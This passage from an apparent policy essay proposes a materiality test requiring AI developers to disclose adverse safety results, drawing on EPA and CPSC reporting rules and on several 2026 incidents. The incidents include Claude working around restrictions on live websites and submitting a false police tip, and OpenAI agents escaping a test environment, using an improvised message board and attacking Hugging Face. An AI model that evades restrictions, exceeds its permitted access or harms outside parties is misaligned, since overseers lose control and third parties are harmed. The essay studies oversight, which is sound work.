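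Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed a damaging gap in the company's own safeguards. Its filters against biological weapons had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logs that would have drawn attention to dangerous conversations.

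Anthropic then used one of its models to search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The check is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic wrote that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors. If 19 of the 378 red-teaming conversations (5%) came from such people, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about one time in five. The staff also depended on the model to flag the right conversations.

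The discovery led Anthropic to correct its February report, which had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. It also warned that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely. The correction is close to what the patent office requires of applicants who discover that an earlier statement was wrong, though Anthropic waited about four months after closing the gap to tell the public.

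Anthropic also asked a copy of Claude Mythos 5 to check part of the draft report for omissions and excessive redactions, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The model wrote that the draft was largely faithful but that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports." It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's behavior when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the incident secret. An AI system is hardly an independent reviewer of its own developer, but without its review outsiders would not have known how important the redacted incident was.

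In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

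In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." A legal duty to report known incidents would not have applied until Anthropic noticed the tip, so only better monitoring could have shortened the delay before then.

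As with the Hugging Face breach, nobody was hurt, so state incident laws probably didn't require a report. A regulator might also have considered one false tip trivial. But a series of incidents in which models get around restrictions on live websites is plainly important, which is a reason to judge such incidents together.

Companies can also make a result less adverse by changing the claim it counts against. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous people. The company rewrote it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give significant help to such people but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same evidence could have counted against the company's claim. Anthropic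 disclosed the change, and the new wording may be better. But a disclosure duty that depends entirely on a developer's own claims would cover less evidence whenever the developer weakened a claim.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described a motive for moving such lines. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because crossing a threshold could force a costly slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher adds that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner policy to comply with California's law. A thinner policy can leave less to disclose under that law.

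### Surveys of company openness

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares more companies. In July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. For sharing information, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−, and Meta received a D+. The other five received a D or D−.

Only two of the ten indicators behind these grades concern risks and incidents. The others include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, has signed voluntary commitments and answered the institute's survey. The grades are therefore a better guide to general openness than to candor about bad results. The panel worked from public documents and the companies' own answers, so it could not discover a result that a company had withheld. Its evidence also covers only the period up to June 3, so the grades don't reflect Anthropic's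 August report or anything that followed.

Hiding a result is only one way to keep people from learning about a risk. Drawing on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries, Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, distinguish four:

- Influencing what research the company does and how.
- Controlling who sees the information, inside and outside the company.
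- Shaping how people interpret the evidence and how much they trust it.
- Avoiding or limiting recognition of the risk.

A duty to disclose adverse results mainly governs who sees the information. It would have little effect on a company that never ran a revealing test, or that defined its threshold so that no result would cross it. Ezell and Bucknall's proposals reflect this by going beyond disclosure. They include protecting whistleblowers and limiting confidentiality, which would help information get out, but also requiring companies to run certain experiments and moving risk assessments outside the company.

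### Omissions that outsiders can't see

Companies revealed almost all the known omissions themselves or let an evaluator do so. Anthropic gave METR the private report, disclosed the gap in its filters and published its own model's criticism. Google released the model card that cast doubt on its spokesperson's answer. No regulator uncovered any of these cases by searching a company's records.

The known cases are therefore a biased sample. Counting them would make Anthropic look like the worst offender, although the institute's panel rated it the most open. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have no similar gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have found them and said nothing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic had revealed, but only on the assumption, which nobody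 outside the company can check, that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it."

These cases also don't show whether anyone meant to mislead. The private version of the August report shows that Anthropic knew its speed-up might exceed two, but not why it left this out of the public version. The company may have wanted to appear below its threshold, protect its secrets or give a shorter answer. Under an objective test, a regulator could decide whether the omission was material without knowing the reason for it.

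## A materiality test for AI developers, worded and applied

To put an objective test like this into law, legislators would need a counterpart for each part of the lawyers' rule. Most are easy to find:

| Lawyers' rule | Developer's filing |
|---|---|
| The position the lawyer argues | The safety claim the developer makes |
| Authority in the controlling jurisdiction | Evidence about a danger threshold that the regulator or the developer has adopted |
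| Directly adverse | Counts against the claim, even if the developer has an answer |
| The opponent has not disclosed it | The regulator does not already have it |
| The lawyer knows of it | The company knows of it |
| A reasonable judge | A reasonable regulator with the relevant technical knowledge |
| The right to distinguish the case | The right to dispute the result |

A developer can stay silent about a danger or weaken its own threshold. The rule should therefore require developers to make a claim about each major danger, and it should cover evidence about the regulator's thresholds as well as the developer's own.

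An equivalent of the controlling jurisdiction is harder to find because developers test many versions of a model. A result from last month's version does not settle how dangerous the finished model is, just as the Hittle decision did not bind Cindrich. He still wanted to see the decision because the facts and issues were the same. By that reasoning, a developer should disclose an alarming result from an earlier version unless later training has changed the model so much that the result provides no information about the finished version.

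The exception for cases the opponent has already cited has a parallel in the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires American chemical companies to report evidence of substantial risks. A company need not report if it has "actual knowledge" that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already has adequate information. EPA guidance in the Federal Register (2003) adds other exemptions, such as one for findings that have appeared in scientific publications. Under an AI law with only the Act's exception, telling a different government office about a problem, or expecting an outside evaluator to find it, would not excuse a developer from reporting it.

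### An illustrative rule

The wording below is only an illustration and does not come from any law or bill.

1. Before releasing a frontier model, using it internally or testing it with safeguards switched off, a developer must file a safety claim about each danger the regulator lists for that activity. The claim must state the conditions under which it holds, and the developer must file a new one if they change.
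2. The developer must disclose any adverse result it knows of if a reasonable regulator would consider the result important in assessing the claim, or would feel misled on learning that the developer had left it out. A result is also adverse if it suggests that the model has crossed a threshold the regulator has adopted.
3. The developer must consider results together as well as separately. It is no defense that a result would not have changed the regulator's decision.
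4. A developer knows of a result once it reaches an employee or contractor able to recognize its significance, or once an automated monitor flags it. The developer also knows whatever a reasonable search of its records would have found.
5. The filing must include every result that meets this test. If the developer learns of another one later, it must send a brief notice within three working days and a full account within 30 days, without waiting for certainty.
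6. The developer may dispute a result and need not admit that the model is dangerous. It must supply the test conditions, the number of attempts and the records needed to check its explanation.

### Whose knowledge counts, and when

The knowledge clause is based on tests from two American agencies. Under the EPA's guidance, a company is considered to have information once it reaches an officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Imputed knowledge* (2014) sets nearly the same test. Either test would have covered Massey, where the lawyers who knew about Kopf did not sign the filing.

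The EPA's version might not have covered North Anna, because the engineer who heard about the fault did not understand what it meant. The CPSC deals with this problem by also treating a company as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. At North Anna, due care would at least have meant talking to another geologist after a geology professor warned of serious faulting.

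Neither agency's rule addresses evidence that only software has processed. A monitor at an AI company may flag a transcript that no employee opens, so the draft treats the flag itself as the developer's knowledge. This gives developers a reason to read their alerts, but also a reason to make their monitors less sensitive, so the regulator should ask how they set that sensitivity.

The EPA's guidance also makes individual employees responsible for reporting. A company can relieve them of this duty by setting up a procedure for internal reports. It must then tell the employee in writing whether it passed the report to the agency and, if it did not, that the employee has a protected right to report it directly. This would suit AI developers well, because an engineer who noticed an alarming run would get a written answer that investigators could later read.

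The EPA gives companies 30 calendar days to report most evidence, though it wants them to phone in emergencies as soon as they know of them. The CPSC requires initial notice within 24 hours. Under CPSC (2005), a company can give that notice by any means but should confirm it in writing within 48 hours. The draft follows the CPSC in requiring a short early notice and the EPA in setting a 30-day deadline for the full account. Early notices about test results will often be wrong, so the regulator should treat them as provisional.

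Safety claims can also go out of date without any alarming result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The draft applies the same idea to developers. If a claim depends on a model having no internet access, the developer must file again before connecting the model.

The right to dispute a result comes from the CPSC, which lets a company report a product while denying that it is hazardous. Commission staff can then investigate and form their own view. Messitte offered lawyers much the same arrangement. Early reporting is less frightening when a company can report without admitting a hazard.

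None of this proves that companies obey such rules. In 1991 the EPA announced a one-time program to collect reports that chemical companies should already have filed, so it evidently suspected that some were missing.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator blocks any model it thinks has at least a 10% chance of being dangerous. After reading a developer's filing, it puts the chance at 4%. Out of 1,000 models with similar filings, 40 would be dangerous and 960 safe.

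The developer has left out one result, which half of dangerous models would produce but only a tenth of safe ones. The result would therefore appear in 20 dangerous models and 96 safe ones, so a model that produces it has a 20 in 116 chance of being dangerous, or 17%. The regulator would have blocked the model had it seen the result, so the result is material under both the importance question and a but-for test.

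Now suppose the missing result is weaker, so that half of dangerous models and a quarter of safe ones would produce it. Then 20 dangerous models and 240 safe ones would produce it, and the chance of danger is 20 in 260, or about 8%. The regulator would still have allowed the release, so under but-for materiality the developer could leave the result out. Under the importance question the developer would have to disclose it, because few regulators would be indifferent to evidence that nearly doubles the risk and brings it close to the limit.

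The calculation is quicker with odds. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, and a result that is five times likelier if the model is dangerous multiplies the odds by five. If several results are independent, their effects multiply:

| Withheld results | Odds of danger | Chance of danger | Blocked at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 24 | 4% | No |
| One, twice as likely if dangerous | 2 to 24 | 8% | No |
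| One, five times as likely | 5 to 24 | 17% | Yes |
| Two, each twice as likely | 4 to 24 | 14% | Yes |
| Three, each twice as likely | 8 to 24 | 25% | Yes |

A 10% chance that the model is dangerous is odds of 1 to 9. To raise the odds to that level from 1 to 24, or 4%, a single result must be about 2.7 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't. If the rest of the filing had been more reassuring and left the chance at 1%, the result would have to be 11 times as likely. So a but-for test lets a developer leave out stronger evidence of danger when the rest of the filing is more reassuring, which is a poor rule when the developer chooses what goes into the filing.

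The three weaker results show why the regulator has to judge omissions together. Each one alone raises the chance of danger only from 4% to 8%, so the developer could argue that no single omission made a difference. It could also argue that any two of the results are enough to block the model, so disclosing the third would have changed nothing. A but-for test applied to one result at a time might excuse all three omissions, although together the results raise the chance to 25%.

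The importance question has the same problem when each result is even weaker. A result that is 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe raises the chance of danger only from 4% to 6%, and a regulator might not miss it if it were left out. Five such results together raise the chance to 24%. In a similar example from the EPA's guidance, dizziness in a group of workers exposed to a chemical might not be reportable by itself, but it could be when early experiments also show that the chemical affects the nervous system.

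Multiplying the odds is correct only if the results are independent. If the same grading error produced all three, they count as no more than one result, and the chance stays at 8% or lower. A favorable result that is half as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one cancels out one of the three. The regulator therefore needs to know about every test, including the ones that went well.

Regulators will seldom have numbers this precise, and a developer could argue at length about whether a result is twice as likely or three times as likely. The misled question avoids that argument. Suppose a developer writes that its model failed every attempt, but knows of one success that was almost certainly a grading error. The success might raise the chance of danger only from 4.0% to 4.4%, but the regulator would still have good reason to feel misled.

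### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer claims that a model can't plan an attack on a water system, citing eight failed attempts. Two months after release, a product team gives the model better tools, and it succeeds in three of eight attempts. The original filing was honest, but the claim now looks wrong, so the draft requires a notice within three working days. The developer might answer that no real attacker could afford the new setup. That is a fair argument about how much weight to give the result, and it belongs in the full account. If the developer had known about the successes when it cited the failures, the original filing would have been a half-truth.

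A noisy result is harder. Suppose a model succeeds once in eight attempts at a dangerous task, and the success may be a grading error. How much this matters depends on how often the grader makes mistakes. Assume that a dangerous model really succeeds one time in eight and a safe one never does:

| Failures wrongly marked as successes | Chance that a safe model shows one success in eight | Chance that a dangerous model does | Effect on a 4% estimate |
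|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 39% | Rises to 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 38% | 32% | Falls slightly |

The same score can be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on how careful the grader is. A developer that knows its grader is careless could reasonably leave the success out of its main findings, as long as it doesn't claim that every attempt failed. If it doesn't know the grader's error rate, it should disclose the success and say that the error rate is unknown. More attempts would help, but the developer shouldn't delay the notice to finish them. A low success rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because if a model succeeds one time in 100, an attacker who can try 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

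The draft has no exception for unfinished tests. Suppose a company plans 100 runs of a simulated cyberattack and stops after 30 because another team needs the computers. The model has already got most of the way into the network several times. The EPA also expects chemical companies to report preliminary results from incomplete studies where appropriate. If the draft exempted unfinished tests, a developer could stop every test that began to go badly and disclose only the completed ones, leaving no bad results in its record. If an unfinished test has produced nothing alarming, the developer needs to report only how far it got and why it stopped, which takes one line.

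The Hugging Face breach tests the knowledge and timing clauses. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a team inside OpenAI had noticed agents using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) dates this to late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's technical report says that agents caused an outage in early July by compromising the software they had used to communicate. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

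If the regulator's list had included escape from a test environment, the draft would have required OpenAI, before switching off the safeguards, to claim that the environment was isolated. The unauthorized internet access in May directly contradicted such a claim, and the team that saw it could surely have recognized this. OpenAI would have had to notify the regulator by early June, more than a month before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

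This was harder to judge in May, when nobody knew that the agents would attack another company and a reasonable regulator might have dismissed the message board as a curiosity. The internet access is different, because isolation was the main reason it seemed acceptable to run the models without safeguards. Nobody can say whether a regulator would have stopped the test, so a developer that kept quiet would have had a good defense under a but-for standard.

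A regulator would have learned much more from the breach about how well OpenAI could contain and monitor its own models than about the models' hacking ability. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack.

Existing law handled the case badly. California decided that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI itself wants California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has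 since sued the company, but the suit attributes the breach to a lack of safeguards (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*), so it may do little to settle what developers have to report.

### Vagueness, over-disclosure and avoided tests

Legislators could add several things to the draft to deal with its weaknesses:

| Addition | Helps most with | Leaves unsolved |
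|---|---|---|
| Listed categories and worked examples | Vagueness | Dangers nobody has foreseen |
| Ranked summary | Over-disclosure | The developer chooses the ranking |
| Duty to test | Avoided tests | Tests the regulator doesn't know to require |
| Protection for prompt reporting | Old results and fear of lawsuits | Companies that expect never to be caught |
| Independent internal reviewer | Partisan judgment | The reviewer's salary comes from the company |

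Developers would probably complain that "important" is too vague, as chemical companies did about "substantial risk." The chemical companies' reporting duty took effect in 1977, and commenters were still asking for "bright lines" in 1993, when 49 companies and industry associations responded to the EPA's proposed new guidance on contamination.

EPA guidance now exempts companies from reporting contamination at or below certain official safety levels. For the gravest effects, such as cancer and birth defects, the guidance gives little weight to how many people are exposed. The EPA (2015) has also posted an older guide in which it ruled on case studies supplied by the Chemical Manufacturers Association. An AI regulator could likewise rule on borderline test results that developers send in, and publish its rulings without naming the companies. It would have to update those rulings often, because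 a task that alarms specialists this year may be routine next year.

Under the draft, developers could also swamp a regulator with useless reports, as happened to patent examiners and the FDA. The easiest protection is a ranked summary. The developer would describe and explain each of its most important adverse results in a few pages and put the rest in a searchable appendix. The regulator should treat an important result that appears only in the appendix as an omission.

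The EPA also exempts evidence that only confirms a well-established harm from the same chemical. If a developer already accepts that its model can help people make known weapons, the regulator gains little from another test confirming this. A similar exemption for AI developers should not cover dangers still in dispute, because a few weak results can add up to a strong case.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to disclose could deter some developers from testing rigorously. The draft has this problem too, because a reasonable search of the records won't find a test that nobody ran. A duty to test is the most important addition, though also the most expensive. The regulator could set a minimum standard of testing for each listed danger, including how much effort to put into elicitation, and treat a claim without adequate tests as unproven.

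Kolt and colleagues also suggest protecting companies from legal liability that arises from their reports. The protection should cover the reporting but not harm the model causes. Otherwise, a developer could excuse a reckless release by pointing out that it had reported the danger beforehand.

Companies that find an old, unreported result need a reason to come forward. In its 1991 program, the EPA set fixed penalties for late reports and capped each company's total. An AI regulator would have to set such penalties below what a company would pay, on average, for staying silent. If the fine for hiding a result is $10 million and investigators catch one case in ten, that average is $1 million, and the penalty for reporting late must be lower than that.

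An internal reviewer would read the test results before learning what the company hopes to claim. The reviewer should be free to write to the regulator without the company's permission. Otherwise, an executive could overrule the reviewer without the regulator finding out.

### Secrets, hazards and compelled speech

Kolt and colleagues would give different readers different information, to protect trade secrets and keep hazardous details from attackers. Only the government would receive details of how a developer builds its models, while other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks. The government could also divide sensitive material internally, giving hacking results to cybersecurity specialists and biology results to biosecurity specialists.

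For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read it at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize records that are too sensitive to share. An AI summary can omit the same things a developer would, so the regulator should at least control the instructions given to the AI.

These arrangements can keep the details of a result confidential while disclosing that the result exists. A regulator can learn that a model completed a difficult step in making a pathogen without receiving the instructions for that step. The developer could keep the full transcript on its own premises, where the regulator's specialists could read it. Keeping the transcript there also limits the damage if someone hacks the regulator.

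In the United States, developers might argue that the draft violates their freedom of speech by forcing them to make statements. The duty to report results is the easier part to defend because it covers facts, the reports go to a regulator instead of the public, and the developer can dispute what the results mean. American courts have generally been more tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose facts than of laws that make them express opinions.

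The duty to file a safety claim is more vulnerable, because whether a model is safe is partly a matter of opinion. Legislators could reduce the risk by letting a developer answer that it doesn't know and then list the tests it has run. An honest admission of ignorance would probably also be more useful to a regulator than a confident claim made only because the law required one.

### Regulators who can't use the evidence

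The draft depends on what a reasonable regulator would think, but the actual regulator may have few specialists and little money. Kolt and colleagues list four things a government body needs before it receives this kind of information: security to protect it, technical skill to understand it, power and resources to act on it, and independence to act impartially. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, concludes that the state still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

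The draft's reasonable regulator is a hypothetical specialist, not the actual official reading the file, so a weak regulator does not lower the standard. A developer couldn't excuse an omission by saying that nobody at the regulator would have understood the result. But disclosure prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Until the regulator has enough staff, the main benefit might be a dated record that investigators can use later.

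If a regulator lacks independence, officials could use a flexible standard to punish a company they dislike. Published examples and a right to appeal to a court would make this harder. Legislators could also reserve the heaviest penalties for deliberate concealment, so that an honest disagreement about the importance of evidence could not ruin a company.

Outside auditors can supply some of the missing expertise. Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, describe four levels of audit assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest. The top two levels were not yet feasible at the time, so even a regulator that hired excellent auditors would have had to rely partly on the developer's candor.
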